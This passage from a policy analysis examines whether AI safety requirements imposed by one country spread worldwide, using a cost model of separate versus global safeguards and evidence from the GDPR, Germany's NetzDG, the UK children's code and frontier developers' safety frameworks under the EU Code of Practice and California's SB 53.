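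Some people would still go undetected under these exceptions. Coded identifiers reveal only exact matches, so a group with twelve cards and twelve networks would be harder to link. Some techniques can compute on encrypted data without revealing the data, but Swire and Kennedy-Mayo note that even sophisticated organisations have made little use of them. No exception can recover logs that the provider never kept, or show what people do with a downloaded model.

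Exporting the records also puts them within reach of the provider's home government, which many supporters of localisation want to avoid. A host government may accept this more readily for twelve flagged accounts than for every conversation its citizens have with a chatbot.

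## When a firm applies one country's rule everywhere

A requirement imposed by one country can spread to others. If a host country makes a provider train its model to refuse requests for attack code, the provider may sell that same model everywhere, and people in countries with no AI law then get the safeguard too. Supporters of host-country conditions place much of their hope in this. Whether it happens depends mainly on how much it would cost the provider to limit the safeguard to one country. Some rules cannot spread this way. For example, a company cannot apply India's rule on payment data in Brazil, because the rule is meant to keep the data in India.

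### The California and Brussels Effects

The political scientist David Vogel described the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. US federal law let California set stricter car exhaust limits than the national ones, and let other states adopt California's limits. Carmakers did not want to lose the state's buyers, so they built cleaner cars, and Congress later moved the national limits towards California's. German carmakers that already met American standards then supported stricter limits in Europe, which their rivals would find harder to meet. Vogel's cases contradicted the common fear that competition between governments always drives standards down.

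Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" in 2012 for the EU's version. The EU regulates only its own market, but companies often find it easier to follow its rules everywhere. Bradford gives five conditions for this:

- The market is large enough that companies would rather comply than leave.
- The EU has regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and powers to write rules and enforce them.
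- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them has usually met the others too.
- The rules apply to inelastic targets, which cannot easily move out of reach. A bank can book a trade in another financial centre, but no company can move Europe's consumers.
- The product or conduct is non-divisible, so the company cannot cheaply follow one rule in Europe and another elsewhere.

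*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* describes the fourth condition slightly differently, as demand that changes little in response to regulation. Under either description, a company cannot escape the rule without giving up customers.

Non-divisibility can be legal, technical or economic. A merger is legally non-divisible because two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe. A company may also have no technical means of separating its European operations, or separating them may cost more than it is worth.

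For general-purpose AI, the EU has a large market and comparatively strict rules, but its regulatory capacity is less certain. Iradukunda (2025), whose work Schwab and colleagues review, considers the AI Office under-resourced for its mandate, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Non-divisibility, the last condition, is the hardest to judge.

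### Adoption by companies and copying by governments

People use "Brussels Effect" for several things. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes the law's own reach beyond the EU, copying by foreign legislatures (which lawyers call the *de jure* effect), and voluntary adoption by companies (the *de facto* effect). The first is ordinary legal compulsion. If a firm in India supplies an AI system whose output its client uses in Germany, the AI Act can apply to that firm directly.

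So far, few governments have copied the AI Act closely. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had two AI laws that followed the EU's approach, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Brazil's bill has still not passed. Korea and Vietnam sort AI systems by risk, as the EU does, but attach different duties to the categories.

*AI regulation*, an article that models competition between regulators as a game, predicts that fragmentation will continue, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because countries have too much at stake to let a foreign government write their AI rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* also finds that the Brussels Effect poorly describes the Act's influence abroad, and argues that governments are better understood as experimenting with rules and learning from one another.

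The two effects can reinforce each other. Once a company meets the EU's rule worldwide, another government can adopt the same rule at little extra cost to that company. The company may welcome a law that holds its local competitors to the same rule, as the German carmakers did.

When a company applies one country's rule worldwide, other countries get the safeguard without having to legislate, but they have no legal means of keeping it if the company changes its policy. A country that copies the rule into its own law gets a regulator who can enforce it.

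Worldwide adoption also doesn't prove that a rule is good. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, criticise Bradford for treating companies' compliance as support for European values when the companies are only avoiding fines and the loss of a market. This criticism may be unfair, because Bradford's five conditions explain adoption without appealing to values. But a requirement that does nothing for safety, or harms it, can spread for the same reasons as a good one.

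### What one version costs, and what two cost

Suppose a host country requires a provider to add a safeguard that costs $20 million to build. Keeping a separate version for that country, with its own updates and tests, costs $15 million a year. The provider could instead use the safeguard everywhere, but it would lose $8 million a year in other countries, where some customers want what the safeguard blocks. The table shows one year's costs, in millions of dollars, based on these invented figures.

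| Choice | If a separate version costs 15 | If a separate version costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the safeguard everywhere | 20 + 8 = 28 | 20 + 8 = 28 |
| Use it only in the host | 20 + 15 = 35 | 20 + 1 = 21 |
| Cheaper choice | Everywhere | Only in the host |

In the first case, the provider applies the rule everywhere, even though this loses it customers. In the second, the separate version is just a geoblock, a few lines of code that switch on the safeguard for users in the host country, so the rule stays local. If the host country brings in only $10 million of profit, the provider leaves in both cases, because even the cheapest way of complying costs $21 million.

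The general rule needs four quantities. Let *B* be the cost of building the safeguard, *S* the cost of a separate version for the host, *L* the loss from using the safeguard elsewhere, and *P* the profit from the host before these costs. The provider then:

- uses the safeguard everywhere if *L* < *S* and *P* > *B* + *L*;
- uses it only in the host if *S* < *L* and *P* > *B* + *S*;
- leaves if *P* is less than *B* plus the smaller of *S* and *L*.

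*B* does not affect the choice between one version and two, because the provider pays it either way. An expensive safeguard may drive a company out of the host country, but if the company stays, the expense does not make the safeguard less likely to spread to other countries. *P* does not affect the choice either. A large market lets a host country obtain a safeguard for its own people, but market size alone does not extend that safeguard to anyone else. Size helps only indirectly, because a company that makes a larger share of its sales in the host country has less business to lose elsewhere, which makes *L* smaller.

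*L* also falls when other countries adopt the same rule. If countries that account for 3 of the 8 adopt it, *L* drops to 5, which makes the worldwide version more attractive, but a geoblock costing 1 is still cheaper. *L* can also be negative. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that customers may take compliance with EU rules as a sign that a product is trustworthy. A company that gains customers this way would use the safeguard everywhere even if a separate version cost nothing.

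The provider pays *B* once but the other costs every year, so over *T* years, *B*/*T* replaces *B* in the rule. With the geoblock, the small host becomes worth serving in the third year, when it has brought in a total of 30 against total costs of 23. With the worldwide version, the provider would need ten years to recover its costs, and few AI models last that long.

The rule leaves out several things that could change the result. A company may not want to explain to Brazilian parents why European children get a safer chatbot. It may expect other countries to demand the safeguard soon, which would make a separate version a waste of money. Someone harmed in a country without the safeguard might sue and point out that the company already had it. These considerations favour a single worldwide version, but a home government that objects to foreign rules may push the company to apply them only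 in the countries that made them.

The company can also ignore the rule and risk a penalty, or change its product so the rule no longer applies. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls the second tactic "avoision" because it falls between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the law did not count as genetically modified. An AI company might likewise keep a system off the EU market, or add a human reviewer who rarely intervenes and argue that the system is not autonomous enough to be covered.

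### Which safeguards spread

The rule's results differ between the three levels of compliance and within each level. The ratings below are judgments about a typical large provider that runs its models on its own servers.

| Safeguard | Cost of keeping it in the host country | Loss from using it elsewhere | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to the regulator | Almost none | Some, as it may reveal trade secrets | Stays local |
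| Published safety report | Cannot be confined | Some, as competitors can read it | Available everywhere |
| Filter or disabled feature | Low | High if customers like the feature | Often stays local |
| Training the model to refuse certain requests | Moderate | Usually low for narrow refusals | Usually spreads |
| Leaving material out of the training data | Very high | High if the model loses useful skills | Spreads, or the provider stays out |
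| Testing before launch | High if launches are simultaneous | Delay elsewhere | Spreads if launches are simultaneous |
| Protecting the parameters from theft | Very high | Slower work for the company's researchers | Spreads |

A firm can usually limit documentation to the country that requires it without much expense. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models and adds up to 17% to development costs. Those amounts could deter a small company, but €400,000 is a small expense for a frontier developer, which could send the AI Office a full report and tell other governments nothing. But if the company publishes a report online for Europeans, anyone in Nairobi can read it too.

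X applied a product-level restriction to Grok's images of people in bikinis only where such images were illegal. A host country can get such a filter quickly but should not expect it to protect people elsewhere. In June 2026, a US order made Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models, which also suggests that providers can treat the same model differently for different users.

Model-level measures are harder to separate by country, some more than others. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for cases where a developer must change something fundamental early on and then maintain two versions in parallel. Removing attack material from the training data for one market would require early forking, because the company would have to train a second model from scratch. Refusal training comes later and costs much less, so a company could produce a European variant. It would still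 have to test and update both variants, doubling that work for every new model.

Security is one of the hardest safeguards to limit to one country. If a provider protected the copies of a model in its European data centres better than those in America, a thief would steal an American copy. The provider therefore has to protect every copy to protect Europeans from a stolen model.

Testing seems just as hard to divide by country, because the provider tests one model and the results apply wherever it is sold. As long as the provider launches everywhere at the same time, a test that the EU requires before launch also happens before launch elsewhere. But the provider could launch in America first and finish the tests before a later European launch, so Americans would use the model before anyone knew the results. GovAI found no such delay for public releases in early 2026.

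A provider that publishes a model's parameters has fewer options. Once a model is available for download, the provider cannot filter it for one country, and a licence that excludes Europeans won't stop a European from downloading a copy. If a country imposes a requirement on such a model, the provider can only change the model for everyone, keep it off the market, or ignore the requirement.

### The forecast of 2022

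In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, Siegmann and Anderljung published an analysis applying Bradford's theory to the proposed AI Act. They tentatively expected both companies and governments to adopt parts of it. They focused mostly on products the Act would class as high-risk, then estimated to make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

They thought worldwide adoption was particularly likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, and certain legal software. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where companies already build different products for different regions. They expected the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy, and cybersecurity to spread more readily than others.

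The proposal had no specific duties for what are now called general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that lawmakers might add some, and lawmakers later did. The two also suggested that developers would want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default, so the models themselves might change. This was a sensible guess, but it assumed that the pressure would come from customers building high-risk products, whereas the Act as passed puts duties directly on the model's provider.

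Another forecast from the same year, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, predicted only a limited Brussels Effect. It noted that EU lawmakers had cited the effect as a reason to pass the law quickly.

Siegmann and Anderljung considered an American equivalent of the Brussels Effect unlikely, because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter laws than the EU. That expectation has held for federal law. But they also raised the possibility of a "California Effect" in AI, and in September 2025 California passed Senate Bill 53, the first US state law aimed at developers of frontier models. This law makes it much harder to tell what the EU has achieved, because it applies to many of the same companies as the EU's rules and requires some of the same things.

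### Is AI compliance divisible?

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree about whether the AI Act can have a Brussels Effect. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, Christoph's *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (2026) starts from the GDPR, which led companies to rebuild the infrastructure that collected, stored and processed personal data. Once they had done so, they had little reason to run a separate, weaker system for other countries.

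On this account, a company has already done the expensive part of AI compliance, which is building the model, so it can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. In the terms used above, *S* was high for the GDPR and is low for the AI Act. The exception that Christoph allows for frontier models holds only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough to affect how companies build those models.

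Iradukunda's *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (2025) bases the opposite conclusion on the Code of Practice, whose safety measures apply to the model itself. In the same terms, *S* is high for the Code, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for its signatories.

Christoph and Iradukunda both accept that frontier models are where the EU could have an effect. Their remaining disagreement is over how many of the Code's requirements a company can meet without changing the model. Christoph's argument is strongest for documents, and Iradukunda's for testing, security and changes to training.

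Iradukunda probably overstates this part of the case. The Code requires a company to keep risk within limits, but a company can often do so by filtering or by vetting customers, and it can do either in only some countries. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens is separate from the model, so the company could switch it off in countries that don't require it. It would have little reason to, since doing so would attract few legitimate customers and could severely damage its reputation. The company might well use such a filter worldwide, then, but because *L* is low rather than because *S* is high.

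Christoph's argument also has a gap. If companies keep identical models across markets, they can easily separate the paperwork by market, but any change the EU does obtain in the model reaches everyone.

Documents may also spread more than the argument about divisibility implies. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team preparing its first safety report under the Code. The team can write the report for Brussels alone or in a form that other regulators can use. Christoph wants the EU to make the second option cheaper by standardising the summary of a model's evaluation. The summary would state which version the company tested, how much access the evaluators had, how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered.

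If test results came in a common format, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could decide whether the tests were good enough without repeating them. Otherwise, the same team might have to prepare five different packages. Schwab and colleagues add a warning from Christoph's later article that companies facing vague requirements build interim packages around their own interpretations, which become costly to unify.

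A portable report would give evidence to host countries that have no evaluators of their own, if the company or the EU agreed to share it. Those countries could use it to warn hospitals or to decide which models their ministries should buy, but the report would not by itself make the model safer.

### What the companies' own documents suggest

If Iradukunda is right, we would expect companies to promise the same testing and security everywhere. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used in 2025 fit this prediction. Each tied safeguards to what a model could do, and none set a lower standard for users outside Europe. At launch, the companies also publish reports on a model's tests and safeguards, called system cards, which normally cover one model without separate European results.

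But most of this came before the Code, which the EU finished writing in July 2025. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, these companies and others, including Meta and xAI, promised governments they would publish such frameworks.

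In May 2025, two months before the Code appeared, Anthropic also introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 under its own policy. These included classifiers to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security for the model's parameters. The safeguards were not limited to Europe.

When Anthropic agreed to sign the Code, it said that the safety frameworks the Code requires "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* similarly presented signing as reinforcing safety and transparency measures that the company already had. Both companies had an interest in looking like leaders rather than followers, but the dates support their accounts. This evidence suggests that the companies had some influence on the EU, which turned existing practice into commitments.

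California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models, and to report critical safety incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are based in California, so the state has direct legal power over them. If one of these companies published a better framework in 2026, it would be difficult to tell whether EU law, California law or both had led to the improvement.

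In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. This supports Christoph, since the law led to more paperwork but no change in the models. Differences between the laws encourage firms to write separate documents. Schwab and colleagues cite a study which found that California's central categories, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in EU law.

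Those differences can also help identify the EU's influence. The best evidence would be a measure that the Code requires and California does not, that a company adopted only after the Code appeared, and that it applies outside Europe. Assessing the risk of harmful manipulation is a good candidate, because it is one of the four risks that every signatory to the Code must examine, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks by AI acting without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control.

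In September 2025, weeks after Google signed the Code, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, which also applies outside Europe. The timing is consistent with EU influence, but the company attributed the change to its own research on manipulation, which had begun earlier. The Code may have sped up the decision or had no effect on it.

OpenAI would be a better test case. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework formally tracked, and a few months later it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to examine manipulation. If it has since resumed such tests, the Code is a likely cause. But if the results appear only in confidential reports to the AI Office, outsiders cannot tell whether they have changed the model.

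Independent evaluation is a weaker candidate. The Code normally requires it, while California asks developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already giving some outside evaluators access to their models before the Code existed, so an increase would be hard to attribute to the Code.

The evidence above suggests one possible change to one framework, but early supporters of the Code expected clearer results by now. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would probably shift companies towards safer practices, and the speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, expected a significant effect by mid-2026. AI Frontiers' prediction may still prove right, since the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026 and much of what companies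 send it is confidential.

The EU may also prevent companies from weakening their existing safeguards, an effect that would not show up as a new safeguard. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of adjusting its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A signatory of the Code has to explain changes to its framework to the AI Office, which makes such a step harder for models on sale in Europe. People elsewhere would benefit only if the company could not easily limit the safeguard to Europe. OpenAI could keep a filter on only for Europeans, but weakening its protection against model theft in America would expose Europeans to the same stolen model.

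## What multinationals did under privacy and platform rules

Enforceable rules on general-purpose AI are only a few months old, but websites and social networks have faced strict privacy and platform rules since 2018, and researchers have measured how companies responded. Some protections spread worldwide, often in a weaker form, but companies limited many others to the country that required them. Occasionally they withdrew a product or launched it late.

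### Changes made everywhere

Most web pages load material from other companies' servers, such as advertisements or scripts that count visitors. Each request can tell the other company something about the reader, particularly if its server replies with a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the same device later. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, counted these requests on 110,706 websites about every two weeks from May 2017 to November 2018. This let them look for a sudden change around 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect.

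The study sorted the sites by where the owner and the audience were. The GDPR applies if either is in the EU. It does not cover a Brazilian newspaper with Brazilian readers, for example. A change on sites like that would be evidence of a Brussels Effect. The table gives the immediate change in the number of outside domains that a site contacted, after allowing for existing trends.

| Owner and audience | All outside domains | Outside domains that set cookies |
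|---|---|---|
| Both in the EU | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| Owner in the EU, audience elsewhere | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Owner elsewhere, audience in the EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Both outside the EU | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Sites beyond the GDPR's reach cut the number of outside domains they contacted by 2.2%, a little under a third of the cut at sites fully covered by the law. They had been contacting about 15 outside domains each, so the cut amounts to about a third of one domain. By mid-November they were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of cookies was back at its old level by October, while on sites that the law covered it stayed lower.

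The Brazilian newspaper's pages could have changed without the paper deciding anything. If an advertising company stops passing readers' data to its partners, every page that loads the company's script may contact fewer servers, wherever the page's owner is based. Changes by suppliers could therefore explain part of the 2.2%. This matters for AI because a model is also a component that many products share.

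Protections for children seem to have spread further. Under the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, which took full effect in September 2021, online services that children are likely to use should make high privacy the default. *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) lists 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced since 2017. Of these, 42 came in 2021, the most of any year. Of the 63 changes to default settings, 25 came in 2021 and only 12 came earlier. In July 2021, for example, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for users under 16, or under 18 in certain countries.

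Defaults do more to protect children than most of what companies do under privacy law, because they work without the child finding a setting or reading a notice. But it is hard to tell how many of the 128 changes applied worldwide, because the companies often did not say. Wood counted announcements, which may cover anything from a minor adjustment to a redesign. Only eight of the 50 companies Wood wrote to for information replied.

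LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy* (2026) describes Wood as a former deputy commissioner of the British privacy regulator, which wrote the code. Wood therefore understands the rules better than most researchers do, and may have a stake in their success.

Wood's second report covers 108 changes on 70 services between 2024 and 2026. Only five platforms answered requests for information this time, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026). Among the same four large companies, the most common kind of change was now a tool such as a parental control. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, sees this as a retreat, because a parent has to find a tool, understand it and switch it on. The companies may instead have already changed the defaults that were easiest to change.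 Still, Wood cites a press report, based on unnamed insiders, that under 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on.

### Changes made for one market

Poki, a free games site with more than 60 million users, changed its service only in Britain. After eight months of talks with 5Rights, a children's rights group, it stopped tracking users' precise location and replaced behavioural advertising. It made these changes for all British users, including adults, so it did not have to check anyone's age, which it evidently found harder than identifying which users were British.

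Many American websites did something similar with the GDPR. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Google and Facebook, which commentators often cite as proof of the Brussels Effect, rewrote their policies for users everywhere in the spring of 2018. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites on 22 May 2018 but did not change the one on its American site.

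Companies commonly added rights to the policies Americans saw but offered them only to users in Europe. Pinterest, for example, did this with the right to have personal data corrected or deleted. Counting new text would have missed this tactic, so Frankenreiter also used a hand-coded sample of 150 American websites. Each site's policy was scored against nine GDPR requirements, once as it applied to Europeans and once as it applied to Americans.

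| In October 2018 | For European users | For American users |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of nine | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Sites meeting more than half the requirements | 52 | 10 |

In all, 58 of the 150 sites promised Europeans more than they promised Americans. Many of the rest had changed little for anyone.

Under the cost rule in the previous section, a site with a larger share of European visitors should be more likely to treat everyone alike, and a very large site should be less likely to, because it can spread the expense of a second system over more users. Frankenreiter tested both predictions on the 70 sites that had strengthened their protections. The share of European visitors made no clear difference, and larger sites were more likely, not less, to treat everyone alike. The predicted chance of doing so was about 24% for a shopping site with 22 million visits a month, about 40%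 for one with 113 million, and 81% for a dating or adult site with 22 million.

These estimates are rough because they cover only 70 sites, but they suggest that reputation mattered more than the cost of separation. People using a dating site care a great deal about who sees their data, and a company as prominent as Google may have hoped to discourage American regulation. If so, such companies benefited from applying the protection elsewhere and might withdraw it once the benefit disappeared. Airbnb's American policy of April 2018 let any user ask for their data to be erased, but by January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

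In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) found that 75% of firms in their hand-coded sample used the same privacy policy on their American and European sites. Unlike Frankenreiter, they consider the spread of EU standards consistent with the cost of running different standards inside one firm. The 75% figure conflicts less with Frankenreiter's results than it appears to, because a single policy can promise Europeans more, as Pinterest's did. The disagreement over cost remains, and neither study measured what the companies spent.

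Privacy policies record promises, and a company can use one sentence in its policy to limit a right such as deletion to some users. Frankenreiter accepts that changes to how a website works may be harder to limit in this way, and cites the results of Peukert and colleagues as an example.

Frankenreiter notes in a summary for ProMarket, an economics publication, that whatever spreads privacy protections could also spread censorship. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) was an early test of this. From January 2018, social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove or block "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and other illegal posts generally within a week. Fines could reach €50 million. Facebook first checked each reported post against its own worldwide rules and removed it everywhere if it broke them. If the post broke only German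 law, Facebook blocked it only in Germany.

The companies' first reports, for January to June 2018, differ so much that they mostly reflect how each company had designed its complaints form. YouTube received about 215,000 complaints and acted on 27% of them, while Twitter received about 265,000 and acted on 11%. Facebook, whose form was hard to find, reported complaints about only 1,704 posts and removed or blocked 21% of those posts. In July 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report. The low removal rates are evidence against the fear that platforms would delete whatever anyone reported, but they do not show how many lawful posts were removed.

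The economists Andres and Slivko compared tweets from Germany with tweets from Austria, which shares the language but did not have the law. They found that hateful language fell modestly in Germany after the law. The method can only detect an effect limited to Germany, so it would have shown none if Twitter had removed hateful German-language posts equally in both countries.

The EU's Digital Services Act has also led companies to make changes for a single market. It requires the largest platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling the user, and in 2023 TikTok announced such an option for Europeans. The Act does not say which feed should be the default, so users have to find the option themselves. The ban on showing children adverts based on profiling was more explicit, and Wood found that all four large companies had announced changes to comply.

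The quickest response came from TikTok in April 2024, when it was testing TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The European Commission announced that it intended to suspend the rewards while it investigated whether they were addictive. TikTok suspended them itself within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to keep the scheme out of the EU, but it made no such commitment for other countries.

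### Withdrawing a product

The GDPR may also have removed small products from the market. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps halved in the following quarters. Because nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, they reasoned that the apps never launched must have included some that would have been. Using a model, they estimated that users lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run.

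This last figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the count of exits is also hard to interpret. Google was tightening its own app requirements in the same period, which could have removed some of the apps anyway. Many apps in an app store have hardly any users, so losing a third of the apps does not imply losing a third of app use. The estimate also does not subtract the harm that the missing apps might have done. If an app left because it relied on personal data it had no right to collect, its exit was an intended effect of the law.

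Large suppliers of web technology lost less business after the GDPR than small ones. Peukert and colleagues found that every kind of supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively little and its market share rose. A small AI provider may likewise find a host country's requirements harder to bear than OpenAI does.

Meta responded differently to Canada's Online News Act, keeping its services running but removing the content the law covered. The Act, passed in June 2023, required large platforms to bargain with publishers over payment for news. To avoid paying, Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August, months before the law took effect. Google, whose search engine would be much less useful without news, agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year.

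A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. The block began shortly before wildfires forced tens of thousands of Canadians to leave their homes, and people could not share news articles about the evacuations on either service. Canada also got no money from Meta. Facebook had imposed a similar block in Australia in February 2021 and lifted it after about a week, when the government agreed to amend its law.

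Whether removing an AI feature in response to a rule counts as a failure depends on what the host country wanted. Canada wanted Meta to keep carrying news and pay for it, but Meta blocked it. A country worried about a chatbot that makes sexual images of real people would be content if the provider removed that feature, and Meta's block shows that a large company can do this quickly for a single country.

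### AI products that reached Europe late

Fritz and Giardini, who run a database of digital regulation, warn that AI firms may stay out of whole markets rather than comply with many different rules. Their examples, from about 2024, were Meta's delayed AI tools in the EU and Apple's decision not to bring its AI to Europe. Both companies launched their AI there in spring 2025. The table lists six of the better-known European cases.

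| Product | Launched elsewhere | Launched in the EU | Rule at issue | Change before the EU launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023, in over 180 countries | July 2023 | GDPR | Clearer information and more user controls |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | No specific rule named | None announced |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR | Text features only at first |
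| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Withheld; the licence excluded people and firms based in the EU | GDPR | None |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law | None announced to the AI |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific rule named | None announced |

Bard is the clearest case of a delay that improved the product. Google postponed the launch in June 2023 after the Irish privacy regulator said the company had not given it enough information. Google then gave users more explanation and more control over their data, and agreed to report back to the regulator after three months. These were privacy measures and did not address whether the model could give dangerous advice.

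Meta's dispute was mainly about training data. In June 2024, the Irish regulator asked Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta said it could not offer a good assistant without them. It launched a limited version of the assistant nine months later, and in May 2025 it began training on the public posts of European adults who had not objected. The dispute delayed the training and gave Europeans a form for opting out.

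Apple objected to a requirement that rival products work with the iPhone, saying this could weaken privacy and security. It had a commercial interest in objecting, because the requirement exposes it to competition. The episode is weak evidence for or against safety rules.

No company in the table blamed its delay on the AI Act's safety duties, which fits GovAI's finding that data protection law was the main legal obstacle. But all six products appeared before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so they don't show whether a provider would hold back a model to avoid those duties. They do suggest that companies usually launch in the EU eventually. Five of the six products did, after two to eighteen months.

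A late launch may protect Europeans a little even if the product stays the same, because users elsewhere will have found some of its faults first.

### Publicity, lawsuits and other countries' rules

Almost all this evidence relies on timing, and other events often coincide with a new law. In March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Website owners might have dropped outside trackers out of embarrassment over the scandal. To check, Peukert and colleagues separated requests to Facebook from requests to other companies. Requests to Facebook fell in most groups of sites after the revelations, but fell much more sharply when the GDPR took effect, so the scandal is unlikely to explain the whole change. The heavy publicity around the GDPR itself, which reached people the law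 did not cover, remains a possible explanation.

The cause of the 2021 peak in children's protections is harder to establish. The announcements Wood collected mention a law only five times and never mention the British code. The evidence linking the changes to the code is their content and timing. Of that year's 25 changes to defaults, 21 appeared in the summer or early autumn, just before the code took full effect. But Meta was also under pressure at home, where 44 American attorneys general urged Facebook in May 2021 to abandon a planned Instagram for children. Wood points out that companies have reasons not to credit a regulator, because doing so might encourage more regulation. The lack of any mention of the code is therefore poor evidence that it had no effect.

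For chatbots, lawsuits may have mattered more than host-country rules. Wood's second report finds it unclear what drove recent safety changes by AI companies, and suggests that new US state laws and court cases over children's suicides may have contributed, as Posos Devrani recounts. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within about a week and launched them the next month, though no European regulator had ordered them.

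Researchers can best separate a rule's effect from other causes when some companies or users are not subject to the rule, as Austrian tweets were not subject to NetzDG. When a provider applies a safeguard everywhere, there is no such comparison group. Studies of this kind will therefore tend to find local effects more easily than worldwide ones.

Causes are especially hard to separate in frontier AI. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in. If OpenAI isolates its tests better in 2027, we won't be able to tell from the timing alone whether the break-in, the Commission's powers or the lawsuit was responsible.

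Wood recommends that companies state which countries each change applies to and keep that information current. The AI Office could ask providers to do the same for each safeguard on a model, and to give its start date and the reason for it. Outsiders can check some of the answers by sending identical requests from several countries, much as reporters tested Grok. Such tests would detect a filter that works only in Europe, but they could not establish why a provider had changed how it trained a model for users everywhere.

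### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier developers resemble Google and Facebook in 2018 more than they resemble the average website, because they are large, closely watched, and worried about regulation at home. Frankenreiter's evidence suggests that such companies are the most likely to give everyone the same protection, but reputation is a big part of why they do it, so the protection may not last. Size alone also doesn't determine how a company responds to regulation. Facebook offered Americans its new privacy policy in 2018, but as Meta it withheld its image-reading models from Europeans in 2024.

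There are also too few frontier developers for statistics of this kind. Peukert and colleagues could detect a change of 2.2% because they had 68,567 websites in the group outside the GDPR's reach. With perhaps a dozen companies, a single company's decision would dominate any average, so researchers will have to rely on case histories and documents.

To judge the effect on AI safety, a host country needs to know what the least careful provider did, and particularly whether it publishes its models for download. If eleven developers stop their models from helping with biological weapons and a twelfth does not, anyone who wants that help can use the twelfth's model. An average would hide this, though it is more useful for privacy, where a 7.6% cut in website trackers leaves readers slightly better off even if some sites did nothing. None of these studies was designed to examine the least careful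 provider.

The biggest difference from AI rules is in what the companies had to change. A right to deletion, a feed without profiling and a block on news links are all documents or product-level measures, which companies can introduce in one country alone. The studies are a fairly good guide to how AI providers will treat similar requirements, such as notices, age checks and filters. They are a much weaker guide to training and security requirements, because no company in them had to do anything comparable to training a second model. They probably understate how far training and security measures would spread to other countries.

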